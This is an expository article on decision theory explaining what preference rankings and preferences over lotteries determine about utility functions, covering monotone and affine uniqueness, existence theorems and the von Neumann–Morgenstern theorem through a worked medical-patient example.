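# What preferences determine about a utility function: monotone and affine transformations

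## Preferences, utility numbers and what "unique up to" means

A utility function gives a number to each outcome a person might get, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes more. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use these functions to describe how people choose and to work out how they ought to choose. The numbers are partly a matter of convention, just as a pencil's length is 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches depending on the ruler, so very different sets of numbers can describe the same person. How much is convention depends on which preferences the numbers are based on. A ranking of outcomes determines only the order of the numbers. If the person's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, they determine all the numbers once a zero and a unit have been chosen.

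At the beginning of the twentieth century, ordinalists such as the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that people's choices are the only secure evidence about utility, and that someone's choice of tea over coffee shows that tea has more utility for them, but not how much more. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this threatened the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, which averages utilities and so needs more than a ranking. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, replied by considering choices between gambles as well as between sure things.

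### Outcomes, preferences and lotteries

An *outcome* is a complete result that a person may care about, with no uncertainty left in it. Take a patient who faces three of them: full recovery, a life with chronic pain, and death. She ranks them in that order. She is in pain now and will stay in pain if she does nothing. A surgeon offers her an operation that cures with 80% probability and otherwise kills. The operation is a *lottery*, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes, with the probabilities known. (A sure outcome counts as a lottery too, one that gives a single outcome with probability 1.)

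The patient's *preference relation* is the record of which of any two options she likes at least as much as the other. Two more familiar notions follow from this one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. She strictly prefers A to B if she likes A at least as much as B and does not like B at least as much as A. She is indifferent if she likes each at least as much as the other. Decision theorists usually assume two things about the relation:

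- *Completeness*: of any two options, she likes at least one at least as much as the other, so no comparison leaves her without an answer.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.

People have disputed both completeness and transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, though completeness looks plausible for a set of investment portfolios. Whether completeness holds depends largely on what a preference is. If it is only a disposition to choose, completeness follows automatically, because a person who has to choose will choose something. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may have no judgement about some pairs. A well-known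 argument for transitivity, the money pump, is that violating it exposes a person to a sure loss. Someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C, should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, which leaves her with A again and less money.

A utility function u *represents* a preference relation if u(A) is at least as high as u(B) exactly when the person likes A at least as much as B. The numbers 100 for recovery, 50 for chronic pain and 0 for death represent the patient's preferences, and so do 3, 2 and 1.

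The usual way to give the operation a number is to calculate its *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities in the lottery. With the first set of numbers, this is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, which is more than the 50 for chronic pain, so the patient should have the operation. If we raise chronic pain to 90 and leave the other two numbers unchanged, her ranking of the three outcomes stays the same. But the operation's expected utility is still 80, which is now less than the utility of chronic pain, so she should refuse.

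### Two ways of changing the numbers

Raising chronic pain from 50 to 90 is a *strictly increasing* (or monotone) transformation, which is any relabelling of the utility numbers that keeps their order. In symbols, it is a function f such that f(x) < f(y) whenever x < y. These transformations can greatly change the gaps between the numbers. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a drinker whose utilities for tea, coffee and milk are 3, 2 and 1. If the only evidence is that she picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, her utilities could just as well be 100, 0 and −8.

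A *positive affine* transformation is much tamer. It multiplies all utilities by one positive number and adds one constant: v = au + b, with a above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses v = 4u + 1, which turns the utilities 0, 3/4 and 1 into 1, 4 and 5. The middle option was three quarters of the way up the old scale and is three quarters of the way up the new one. (Many writers call these transformations "linear". They mean the same thing.)

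Under v = 2u + 10, the patient's first set of numbers becomes 10 for death, 110 for chronic pain and 210 for recovery. The operation's expected utility is then 0.8 × 210 + 0.2 × 10 = 170, still higher than chronic pain's 110. The ranking is the same under any transformation v = au + b with a > 0. Because the probabilities in a lottery sum to one, multiplying every outcome's utility by a and adding b does the same to the lottery's expected utility.

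Every positive affine transformation is strictly increasing, but most strictly increasing transformations are not affine. For example, the change that moved chronic pain from 50 to 90 was not affine, because it left death at 0 and recovery at 100. The only affine transformation that does that has a = 1 and b = 0, which would also have left chronic pain at 50.

### "Unique up to" and the invariance test

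Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, divide the theory of measurement into two problems. The first is to show that numbers can represent the facts, which for preferences means showing that a utility function exists. The second is to determine how freely the numbers can be chosen, and the answer has the form "unique up to" some class of transformations. This means that if a function represents the preferences, then so does every permitted transformation of it, and no other function does.

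The wider the class of permitted transformations, the less information the numbers carry. Suppes and Zinnes give the examples of counting, which leaves nothing to choose, mass, which leaves the choice of unit, and ordinary temperature, which leaves the choice of both unit and zero. They put cardinal utility in the same class as temperature. Finishing places in a race permit a still wider class of transformations.

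| Measurement | Permitted changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people in a room | None | The number itself |
| Mass | Multiplication by a positive number | Ratios |
| Temperature on an ordinary thermometer | Positive affine transformations | Ratios of differences |
| Finishing places in a race | Strictly increasing transformations | Order |

Utility is *ordinal* if only the order of the numbers carries information, and *cardinal* if it is unique up to positive affine transformations.

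This gives a test for statements about utilities. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, Suppes (1959) proposed that a numerical statement has empirical meaning only if its truth value stays the same under every permitted transformation. For example, "The mass of the sun is greater than a million" fails the test because its truth depends on the unit, while "The sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth" passes because it is true in any unit.

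Temperature illustrates the affine case. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the ratio depends on where the scale puts its zero. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 20 to 25, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 18 and 9, which is also two to one. Changing the zero has no effect on a difference, and changing the unit multiplies both differences by the same number.

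Race places give only the order of finish, so even differences between them are not meaningful. They show that the winner beat the runner-up, but 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced only because we chose those numbers, and the third runner may have come in an hour after the second. Comparisons of averages also depend on the numbers chosen, which is a more serious problem for decision theory. Suppose one team takes first and fifth place and another takes third and fourth. The first team has the better average, 3 against 3.5. If we write 9 instead of 5 for the last runner, the order stays the same, but the first team's average becomes 5, which is worse than 3.5. Expected utility is an average, so ordinal utilities have the same problem.

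This kind of mistake is easy to make with real data. Suppes imagines a psychologist whose test scores only rank people, and who proposes that of any two people, the one with the lower ratio of score to age has the lower IQ. One subject is 7 years old and scores 3. Another is 12 and scores 7. The first has the lower ratio, 3/7 against 7/12, so if the first subject's IQ is at least as high as the second's, the pair refutes the hypothesis. But the scores only give an order, so the psychologist could have written 6 instead of 3. The first subject's ratio would then be higher, at 6/7, and the pair would no longer refute the hypothesis, even though the facts about the subjects are the same.

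A statement can be false and still pass the test. Roberts (1985), quoted in *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement*, gives the example of a man who claims to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo. His claim is false in both pounds and kilograms, so it is meaningful. Suppes found a logical problem when he tried to state the test for a formal language. "This stone has mass 4", with no unit, fails, and so does its denial, yet "either it has mass 4 or it does not" passes because it is true in every unit. He tried applying the test to each part of a sentence separately, but then meaningful truths can have meaningless consequences. He then explored a logic with "meaningless" as a third value beside true and false. The plain version of the test is enough for the simple comparisons that matter with utilities.

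### What the patient's numbers mean

The same test classifies statements about the patient. In the second column of the table, every strictly increasing transformation is permitted, and in the third, only positive affine transformations are.

| Statement | Survives every strictly increasing transformation? | Survives every positive affine transformation? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery has a higher utility than chronic pain | Yes | Yes |
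| The operation has a higher expected utility than chronic pain | No | Yes |
| The step from death to chronic pain is larger than the step from chronic pain to recovery | No | Yes |
| Recovery has twice the utility of chronic pain | No | No |
| Chronic pain has a utility of 50 | No | No |

The last two rows fail either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, without further assumptions, an option has utility only relative to other options.

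Which column applies depends on what we know about the patient. A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes determines a utility function that is unique up to strictly increasing transformations. If preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the utility function on outcomes whose expected value represents those preferences is unique up to positive affine transformations.

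The difference between the two matters to anyone who wants a machine to act on a person's preferences. Suppose a hospital lets a program choose treatments for patients who cannot speak for themselves. Its designers had earlier asked this patient which outcome she preferred in every possible pair, so they know only her ranking. The program needs numbers to evaluate the operation, and the designers have to choose them. If they assign 50 to chronic pain, the program chooses surgery, and if they assign 90, it leaves her as she is. Both numbers are consistent with every answer she gave, but unless she is indifferent about the operation, one of them makes the program go against her wishes in a life-and-death decision.

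If death has utility 0 and recovery has utility 1, the operation has an expected utility of 0.8. By her own standards, the patient is better off with the operation if chronic pain has a utility below 0.8, and better off without it if that utility is above 0.8. The designers can tell from her ranking only that the utility of chronic pain is between 0 and 1.

On the other hand, the designers don't need to discover her "true" numbers. Arbital's *Utility function*, an explanatory article, describes an agent with utilities of 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. Doubling these numbers, or adding 5 to each, changes none of its choices, because the step from vanilla to chocolate is still 60% of the size of the step from nothing to vanilla. Likewise, if the patient's preferences satisfy the axioms, a program that used her utilities doubled and shifted up by ten would accept and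 refuse the same operations as she would.

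## What a ranking of outcomes determines

The numbers 100, 50 and 0 represent the patient's ranking of recovery above chronic pain above death, and so do 3, 2 and 1. In general, if u represents a person's ranking, then another function v represents the same ranking if and only if v = f(u) for some function f that is strictly increasing on the values u takes.

### The uniqueness proof

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) proves one direction in a single line. The person likes A at least as much as B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Since f is strictly increasing, this holds exactly when f(u(A)) ≥ f(u(B)), which is the same as v(A) ≥ v(B). So v represents the ranking too.

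For the other direction, suppose that u and v both represent the ranking. We need an f that turns u into v. For each number t that u gives to some outcome, pick an outcome A with u(A) = t, and let f(t) be v(A). The function f is well defined because every such choice of A gives the same f(t). If u(A) = u(B), the person is indifferent between A and B, so v(A) = v(B). The function is also strictly increasing. If s < t, with u(A) = s and u(B) = t, the person strictly prefers B to A, so v(A) < v(B), which means f(s) < f(t).

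For the patient, f(0) = 1, f(50) = 2 and f(100) = 3. f is undefined at 70, because none of her outcomes has utility 70. With three outcomes, it is easy to extend f to a strictly increasing function on all numbers, but this is not always possible. *Problem Set Two*, a set of worked exercises on utility, gives a counterexample. Suppose the outcomes are sums of money gained or lost, and more is always better. One utility function is V(x) = x, and another is U(x) = x for losses and zero, with U(x) = x + 1 for gains.

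The function that turns V into U jumps at zero, so a permitted transformation need not be continuous. The function f that turns U back into V cannot be extended to all real numbers and remain strictly increasing. It leaves numbers up to 0 unchanged and subtracts 1 from numbers above 1, and U takes no values in between. If we extended f to 0.5, f(0.5) would have to be above f(0) = 0 but below f(1.01) = 0.01, f(1.001) = 0.001 and so on, and no such number exists. This is why the theorem requires f to be strictly increasing only on the values u takes.

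### When a utility function exists

The theorem assumes that at least one utility function represents the ranking. If a person strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent these preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

Many people's answers contain such inconsistencies. Osborne and Rubinstein posted an online questionnaire with 36 comparisons between nine holiday packages. By April 2018 they had about 1,300 responses, and only 15% contained no violations of transitivity. A quarter of the respondents violated it among three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. The questionnaire was long and the packages were hard to compare, so these figures are a poor guide to how often people are inconsistent in everyday choices.

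If the ranking is complete and transitive and there are finitely many outcomes, a utility function exists. Osborne and Rubinstein construct one by elimination. They give 1 to the outcomes the person likes least, remove them, give 2 to the least liked of the rest, and continue until nothing is left. For the patient, this gives 1 for death, 2 for chronic pain and 3 for recovery. They also apply it to a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats, where a filmgoer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. The seats are numbered from 1 to 2,000, and the seat in row r and column c gets 50r − c + 1.

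The same is true of a *countable* set of outcomes, which is one whose members can go into a list, even an endless one. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, works down the list:

- The first outcome gets 0.
- If the person is indifferent between a new outcome and an earlier one, it gets the same number.
- If the mth outcome is better than everything before it, it gets m, and if it is worse than everything before it, it gets −m.
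- Otherwise it gets a fraction between the numbers of its nearest neighbours among the earlier outcomes.

There is always room for one more, because between any two different numbers there is a fraction.

Whole-number utilities cannot represent every ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a person who ranks the positive integers by putting every even number above every odd number, and otherwise prefers larger to smaller. The utilities of the odd numbers must keep rising but stay below the utility of 2, which is impossible with whole numbers because they would eventually pass it. Giving each odd n a utility of −1/n and each even n a utility of n does represent the ranking.

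### A ranking with no utility function

When the outcomes are too many to list, completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that a utility function can represent the preferences. Suppose a man ranks possible lives by their length and uses comfort only to break ties. If we measure length and comfort from 0 to 1, each life is a point (length, comfort) in a square. He prefers (0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.9) because it is longer, and (0.2, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8) because it is equally long and more comfortable. Such preferences are called *lexicographic* because they work like the order of words in a dictionary. They are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them.

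To see why, suppose that some function u did:

1. For every length x, he prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). The numbers between them form an interval.
2. If a is a greater length than b, he prefers (a, 0) to (b, 1), since even the least comfortable longer life beats the most comfortable shorter one. So u(a, 0) is greater than u(b, 1), and the interval for a lies entirely above the interval for b.
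3. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of whole numbers. Pick one from each. Since the intervals do not overlap, each length now has a rational number of its own.
4. There are not enough rational numbers for this. They are countable, but the numbers from 0 to 1 are not.

The last step is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. Given any list of decimals between 0 and 1, we can use the digits 4 and 5 to write a new decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new number differs from every number on the list, so the list is incomplete.

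Osborne and Rubinstein trace the example to a footnote in a 1954 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a version in which just two levels of comfort are enough to rule out a utility function. The problem comes from the continuum of lengths, not from the strict priority of length over comfort. The filmgoer's preferences are lexicographic too, but they have a utility function. If the man counted length in whole days, the number of days plus half his comfort score would represent his preferences, because comfort could never make up for a lost day.

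The argument also assumes that utilities are ordinary real numbers. Rizza represents lexicographic rankings with *non-Archimedean* numbers, which include infinitesimals. If ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number, then x + εy ranks the man's lives correctly.

### The general condition for existence

A ranking can have a utility function even if the outcomes are uncountable, as when a person ranks sums of money and prefers more to less. The general condition is that some countable subset of the outcomes is *order-dense*. This means that whenever the person strictly prefers A to B, and neither is in the subset, some member of the subset ranks strictly between them. (Outcomes between which the person is indifferent count as one.) For sums of money, the rational amounts are such a subset. The man's lives have no such subset, because it would need a member at every length, and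 there are uncountably many lengths.

Fishburn proves that a utility function exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive and has a countable order-dense subset. He bases his proof on an outline by Garrett Birkhoff and notes that it is similar to Debreu's. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, traces the modern proof to a theorem by Cantor on ordered sets.

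To build the function, Fishburn first adds some outcomes to the subset, keeping it countable, so that no remaining outcome ties with a member. He then numbers the members with the listing method and gives each remaining outcome a number between those of the members below it and those of the members above it. If the person prefers one remaining outcome to another, the two get different numbers because some member lies between them. Conversely, if a utility function exists, he finds an order-dense subset by taking one outcome whose utility lies in each interval with rational endpoints that contains any utilities, and adding the outcomes on either side of any gaps. There are only countably many gaps, since they do not overlap and each contains a rational number.

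The condition can fail even for outcomes on a line. Fishburn considers someone who ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero and, of two numbers equally far away, prefers the positive one. No number ranks between −0.3 and 0.3, or between any other such pair, so an order-dense subset would have to contain at least one number from every pair. There are uncountably many pairs, so the subset would be uncountable.

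Fishburn admits that order-denseness has no simple, intuitive interpretation. Economists usually assume *continuity* instead. A ranking is continuous if, whenever a person strictly prefers A to B, she also prefers everything close enough to A to everything close enough to B. Debreu's theorem is that every complete, transitive and continuous ranking of a convex set of bundles of goods has a continuous utility function. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Debreu's original proof had a gap, which he closed in 1964.)

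Dean proves a simpler version, without showing that the utility function is continuous. The main step is to show that if the person strictly prefers A to B, something lies strictly between them in the ranking. Suppose nothing does. Then the midpoint of the line from A to B is either at least as good as A or no better than B. It replaces A in the first case and B in the second. As this halving is repeated, the two ends close in on a single point. By continuity, that point is at least as good as A and no better than B, so B is at least as good as A, which contradicts the strict preference for A. Since something always lies in between, a countable set of bundles spread densely through the space is order-dense, and the listing method can begin.

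The man's ranking of lives is not continuous. He prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0), but he ranks (0.999, 1) below (1, 0), and the same is true however close to 1 the length of the shorter life gets.

Continuity also narrows the choice of transformation a little. On a convex set, a continuous utility function takes every value between any two of its values. If f had a jump between two values of the first utility function, the second would skip some values. So f must be continuous if both utility functions are, but it can still stretch some gaps and shrink others by any amount.

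### What survives a change of numbers

Statements about which option is best and statements about indifference both pass the invariance test for rankings. If A has the highest utility on a menu, it still does after any strictly increasing transformation, and equal utilities stay equal.

Suppose the patient refuses the operation and has £240 a month to spend on physiotherapy at £60 an hour and home help at £20 an hour. Let xy represent her ranking, where x is hours of physiotherapy and y is hours of home help, both above zero. Her best choice is 2 hours of physiotherapy and 6 of help, which has a utility of 12. One hour and 9, or 3 hours and 3, would each have a utility of 9. Squaring all the utilities changes 12 to 144 and 9 to 81, but her best choice stays the same.

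The ranking also determines a rate of exchange. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, define the *marginal rate of substitution* of y for x as the amount of y that would just compensate a person for losing a marginal unit of x. Losing a small amount dx lowers her utility by uₓdx, and gaining dy raises it by u_y dy, where uₓ and u_y are the partial derivatives of u with respect to x and y. If she is indifferent to the exchange, the two amounts are equal, so dy/dx = uₓ/u_y.

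Now replace u by v = f(u), where f has a positive derivative. By the chain rule, vₓ = f′(u)uₓ and v_y = f′(u)u_y. The factor f′(u) cancels in the ratio:

vₓ/v_y = f′(u)uₓ / f′(u)u_y = uₓ/u_y.

With u = xy, the rate is y/x. At 2 hours of physiotherapy and 6 of help, the rate is 3, so at the margin the patient would accept 3 hours of help for an hour of physiotherapy. The ratio of the prices, £60 to £20, is also 3. If the rate differed from the price ratio, she could do better by moving money from one service to the other.

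A ranking of outcomes does not determine *marginal utility*, the extra utility from a little more of one good, so it cannot support the old principle that marginal utility diminishes as a person gets more. The table compares four utility functions for the patient's ranking of physiotherapy and home help.

| Utility function | Second derivative in x | Marginal utility of physiotherapy as x rises | Effect of more home help on it | Rate of substitution |
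|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 0 | Constant | Raises it | y/x |
| (xy)² | 2y² | Rises | Raises it | y/x |
| log(xy) | −1/x² | Falls | None | y/x |
| −1/(xy) | −2/(x³y) | Falls | Lowers it | y/x |

All four functions rank every pair of bundles the same way. The square has a positive second derivative and the logarithm a negative one, so whether physiotherapy has diminishing marginal utility depends on which function we choose.

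A ranking also doesn't determine differences or averages, just as places in a race don't. Hicks and Allen number five successive positions in a ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The steps are equal in the first series and grow in the second. We can use a ranking to compare two differences only when one contains the other. For example, the step from death to recovery is larger than the step from death to chronic pain under any numbers that preserve the ranking, because chronic pain ranks between death and recovery.

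### The ordinalists' conclusion

Nineteenth-century economists wanted much more from utility than a ranking provides. Moscati (2011), in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, argues that these three founders of marginal utility theory took measurement to mean finding the ratio of a thing to a unit. Even a cardinal utility would not count as measured by that standard, because its zero is arbitrary.

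According to Hicks and Allen, Irving Fisher pointed out that the theory of market equilibrium uses only what they call directions of indifference. In the mathematical appendix to his *Manuel*, Pareto went further and proved that people's conduct can reveal a scale of preferences but not a particular utility function.

Pareto had built much of his theory before he realised that a ranking of outcomes does not determine a unique utility function, and he never fully revised it. Hicks and Allen set out to complete the revision. Hicks wrote the first part in words, and Allen supplied the mathematics in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II* (1934). They examined each concept in the theory to see whether it depended on a particular choice of utility numbers and, if so, what could replace it.

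They replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, and diminishing marginal utility with the principle that this rate increases as a person swaps one good for another. The patient is indifferent between all bundles with xy = 12. If she starts with 4 hours of physiotherapy and 3 of help, she needs 1 extra hour of help to make up for losing an hour of physiotherapy, 2 more for losing the next hour, and 6 more for the one after that. These amounts are in hours of help, so they are the same whichever utility function represents her ranking.

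The new principle differs in substance from the old one. Pareto at first added a further condition, that the rate should also increase when a person gets more of y without giving up any x. Hicks and Allen say this condition has plenty of harmless exceptions, even though it seems to translate diminishing marginal utility equally well. Exceptions to their own principle would be more serious, because if the rate fell as the person swapped x for y, a point where it equalled the price ratio would be the worst point on her budget.

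Hicks and Allen could also measure how fast the rate of substitution increases. Their *elasticity of substitution* divides the relative increase in the proportion y/x by the relative increase in the rate, along a line of indifference. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and zero for goods that a person uses only in fixed proportions. For the patient it is 1, because her rate of substitution is y/x. A theory based only on a ranking can therefore contain exact quantities, if it expresses them in goods rather than utility.

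Pareto and Francis Edgeworth had called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other. A ranking of outcomes does not determine whether goods meet this definition. Physiotherapy and home help are complementary if we use xy as the utility function, unrelated if we use its logarithm, and in competition if we use −1/(xy), although all three functions give the same ranking. Edgeworth had also defended measurable utility because theories of taxation and industrial conciliation relied on it. Hicks and Allen replied that economists could build more general theories without it, and recover the old ones as special cases by adding an ethical postulate.

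For choices between sure things, a person's ranking determines her utility function only up to increasing transformations. Her best choice, her demand at given prices and her rates of exchange all follow from the ranking, so these choices cannot favour one utility function that represents it over another. Some rankings determine more than this. Debreu proved in 1960 that if preferences over at least three goods are suitably independent of one another, utility can be written as a sum of one term for each good, and such sums are unique up to positive affine transformations. Moscati finds in *Measuring Utility* that economists, rather than simply abandoning cardinal utility, gave it its modern definition between 1910 and 1945, partly through disputes about whether people can compare differences in utility.

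Choices under risk can rule out some of the numbers that fit a person's ranking. If the patient accepts the operation because it has the higher expected utility, chronic pain cannot be at 90 on her scale from 0 to 100, even though 90 fits her ranking. Hicks and Allen claimed that no one's actual behaviour could show one increasing series of numbers to be better than another, which is too strong if behaviour includes choices under risk.

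## What preferences over lotteries determine

If the patient maximizes expected utility and refuses the operation, chronic pain has a utility of at least 0.8 on a scale with death at 0 and recovery at 1. If she would accept a safer operation with a 95% chance of recovery, its utility is at most 0.95. More such questions narrow the range further. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found conditions on her preferences under which the range shrinks to a single number.

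The rule of averaging utilities is much older than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. As is usual, Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, attribute the rule to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Fishburn (1988) explains that Bernoulli began with utilities for sure outcomes and assumed that people should maximise average utility, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern began with preferences between lotteries and derived the averaging rule from them.

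### The four axioms

The axioms are about *mixtures* of lotteries. If P and R are lotteries and λ is a probability, the mixture λP + (1 − λ)R gives P with probability λ and R otherwise. A mixture is itself a lottery, and only its final probabilities matter. For example, if the patient has a 50% chance of getting the operation and otherwise stays in pain, she faces a lottery with a 40% chance of recovery, a 50% chance of chronic pain and a 10% chance of death. The framework therefore can't represent someone's enjoyment or dread of the drawing of lots itself, unless we make that feeling part of the outcomes.

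The patient's preferences satisfy the axioms if the following hold for all lotteries P, Q and R:

- *Completeness*: she can compare any two lotteries, such as the operation and an experimental drug that cures 30% of patients, leaves 60% in pain and kills 10%.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes staying in pain at least as much as the drug, and the drug at least as much as the operation, then she likes staying in pain at least as much as the operation, and likewise for any other three lotteries.
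- *Continuity*: if she strictly prefers P to Q and Q to R, then she strictly prefers some mixture of P and R to Q, and Q to some other mixture of P and R. She prefers recovery to chronic pain and chronic pain to death, so there is a chance of recovery below 100% at which she would have an operation, and a chance above zero at which she would refuse one.
- *Independence*: she likes P at least as much as Q exactly when she likes λP + (1 − λ)R at least as much as λQ + (1 − λ)R, for every λ above zero. Suppose she first needs a scan, and there is a 25% chance that it rules out any treatment and she stays in pain. If she prefers the drug to the operation, she must also prefer "the drug if the scan allows it" to "the operation if the scan allows it".

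Completeness and transitivity apply to rankings of outcomes too, but here they cover many more options. Three outcomes give only three pairs to compare, but there are infinitely many lotteries over them. Schmeidler and Wakker remark that it can be "heroic" to assume that all these lotteries are available. The theorem assumes, for example, that the patient has preferences about a 37% chance of chronic pain and a 63% chance of death, even though no surgeon will offer her that lottery.

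Continuity prevents one lottery from being infinitely better than another. Fishburn sees it more as an assumption for representing preferences with real numbers than as a requirement of rationality. A patient who would refuse any operation that carries a risk of death, however small, violates it. Fishburn still finds the axiom somewhat sensible, and few people in severe pain would refuse a cure because of a one-in-a-billion chance of dying.

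The usual argument for independence treats a mixture as a two-stage lottery. If the scan rules out treatment, the patient stays in pain whichever plan she made, so this possibility gives her no reason to favour either plan. If the scan allows treatment, she faces the choice between the drug and the operation. Her preference between the plans should therefore match her preference between the treatments. Schmeidler and Wakker consider independence the most important innovation among the axioms, though they add that people in experiments violate most of them.

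The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that she likes P at least as much as Q exactly when

Σ P(x)u(x) ≥ Σ Q(x)u(x),

where P(x) is the probability that P gives outcome x, and the sums run over all outcomes. (Each lottery here has finitely many possible outcomes.) This u is her *vNM utility*, and it is unique up to positive affine transformations.

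Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. For independence, mixing R into both lotteries multiplies both expected utilities by λ and adds the same amount to each, so the order cannot change. The converse is more surprising, because the axioms don't involve averages or even numbers for outcomes. The patient need not calculate anything, since the theorem only shows that her preferences match those of someone who does.

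### Building the utilities with a standard gamble

When there are finitely many outcomes, one is best and one is worst. For the patient, these are recovery and death. Let G(q) be the gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. The *standard gamble* asks for the q at which she is indifferent between G(q) and some middle outcome x for certain. Her answer, p(x), will serve as the utility of x. The proof that it works has four steps:

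1. She always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome. Compare G(0.8) with G(0.6). We can split each into a 60% chance of recovery, a 20% chance of death, and another 20% that is recovery in the first gamble and death in the second. By independence, the parts they share do not matter, so she prefers G(0.8). The same argument works for any other two chances.
2. Each outcome has exactly one matching chance. By step 1, there is a point p such that she prefers G(q) to chronic pain for every q above p, and for no q below p. Suppose she preferred G(p) itself to chronic pain. By continuity, she would still prefer it after we mixed in a small enough chance of death. But that would be a gamble with a chance of recovery below p, which contradicts the choice of p. A similar argument shows that she cannot prefer chronic pain to G(p). So she is indifferent at p and, by step 1, nowhere else.
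3. Every lottery is as good to her as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. By independence, she doesn't mind if we replace an outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble. If p(chronic pain) is 0.9, the drug's 60% chance of chronic pain is as good as a 54% chance of recovery and a 6% chance of death. Adding the drug's own 30% and 10% gives G(0.84). In general, the lottery P is as good as the gamble whose chance of the best outcome is Σ P(x)p(x), which is P's expected utility.
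4. By transitivity, she ranks lotteries in the same order as their matching gambles. By step 1, she ranks those by their chance of the best outcome. So the expected value of p represents her preferences.

With these utilities, the patient prefers the drug (0.84) to the operation (0.8), but she would rather stay in pain than have either.

We can use the same method for money. Fishburn considers how to find an amount whose utility is halfway between those of $0 and $100. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, it is the amount that a person likes exactly as much as a coin toss between $0 and $100, so its utility has to be the average of the utilities of $0 and $100.

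### Why only two numbers are free

Now let u be any function whose expected value represents the patient's preferences, whether or not we built it with the standard gamble. She is indifferent between x and the gamble G(p(x)), so the two must have the same expected utility:

u(x) = p(x)u(best) + (1 − p(x))u(worst)

= u(worst) + p(x)[u(best) − u(worst)].

Her preferences determine the chance p(x), so it is the same for every such u. We can choose any values for u(best) and u(worst), as long as u(best) is higher, and the equation then gives the utility of every other outcome.

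If v is another function whose expected value represents her preferences, the same equation holds for v. Solving the first equation for p(x) and substituting it into the second gives v = au + b, where

a = [v(best) − v(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)] and b = v(worst) − a·u(worst).

Both functions put the best outcome above the worst, so a is positive. Conversely, every positive affine transformation of u also works, because it does the same to each lottery's expected utility. This completes the proof. (If the patient were indifferent between all outcomes, every u would be constant, and any two constants differ by an affine transformation too.)

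Some sets of outcomes, such as unlimited sums of money, have no best or worst member. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a short proof for such sets, and Fishburn gives a similar one. Both choose two outcomes that the person is not indifferent between and fix their utilities. An outcome between the two gets its utility as before. For an outcome above both, we find the gamble between it and the lower of the two that is as good as the upper one, then solve for the missing utility. The method is similar for an outcome below both. For example, we can fix death at 0 and chronic pain at 1. Since the patient is indifferent between chronic pain and a 90% chance of recovery, 1 = 0.9 × u(recovery), so recovery gets 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Her new utilities are the old ones divided by 0.9.

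With more outcomes, we can use the theorem to make predictions that her answers could contradict. Suppose we add a life with occasional pain, and she is indifferent between that and a 96% chance of recovery, with death otherwise. Her utility for occasional pain is then 0.96. If we ask her what chance of occasional pain, with death otherwise, is as good as chronic pain for certain, her answer has to be 0.9/0.96, or 93.75%. If she gives any other answer, she violates an axiom, and no utilities for the four outcomes will fit all her answers.

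Denti also proves that one expected-utility maximiser cannot have a coarser version of another's preferences, short of complete indifference. If a guardian satisfies the axioms and likes one lottery at least as much as another whenever the patient does, he either has exactly her preferences or is indifferent between everything. For example, he cannot treat recovery and chronic pain as equally good and both as better than death. The patient is indifferent between chronic pain and a 90% chance of recovery, so he must be too. If recovery and chronic pain are equally good to him, he is also indifferent between recovery for certain and a 90% chance of it. The 10% chance of death then makes no difference to him, so he must think death as good as recovery.

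Affine uniqueness depends on having preferences over enough lotteries. Fishburn warns that a smaller set of lotteries may allow other transformations. If the patient's only options are the three sure outcomes, an operation with an 80% chance of recovery and one with a 95% chance, we can lower the utility of chronic pain from 0.9 to 0.85 without changing any of her preferences. This change is not affine, because the utilities of death and recovery stay the same. Similarly, if an interviewer proceeds by trial and error and the patient refuses the operation at 80% but accepts it at 95%, any utility for chronic pain between 0.8 and 0.95 still fits her answers. Each further question shortens that interval.

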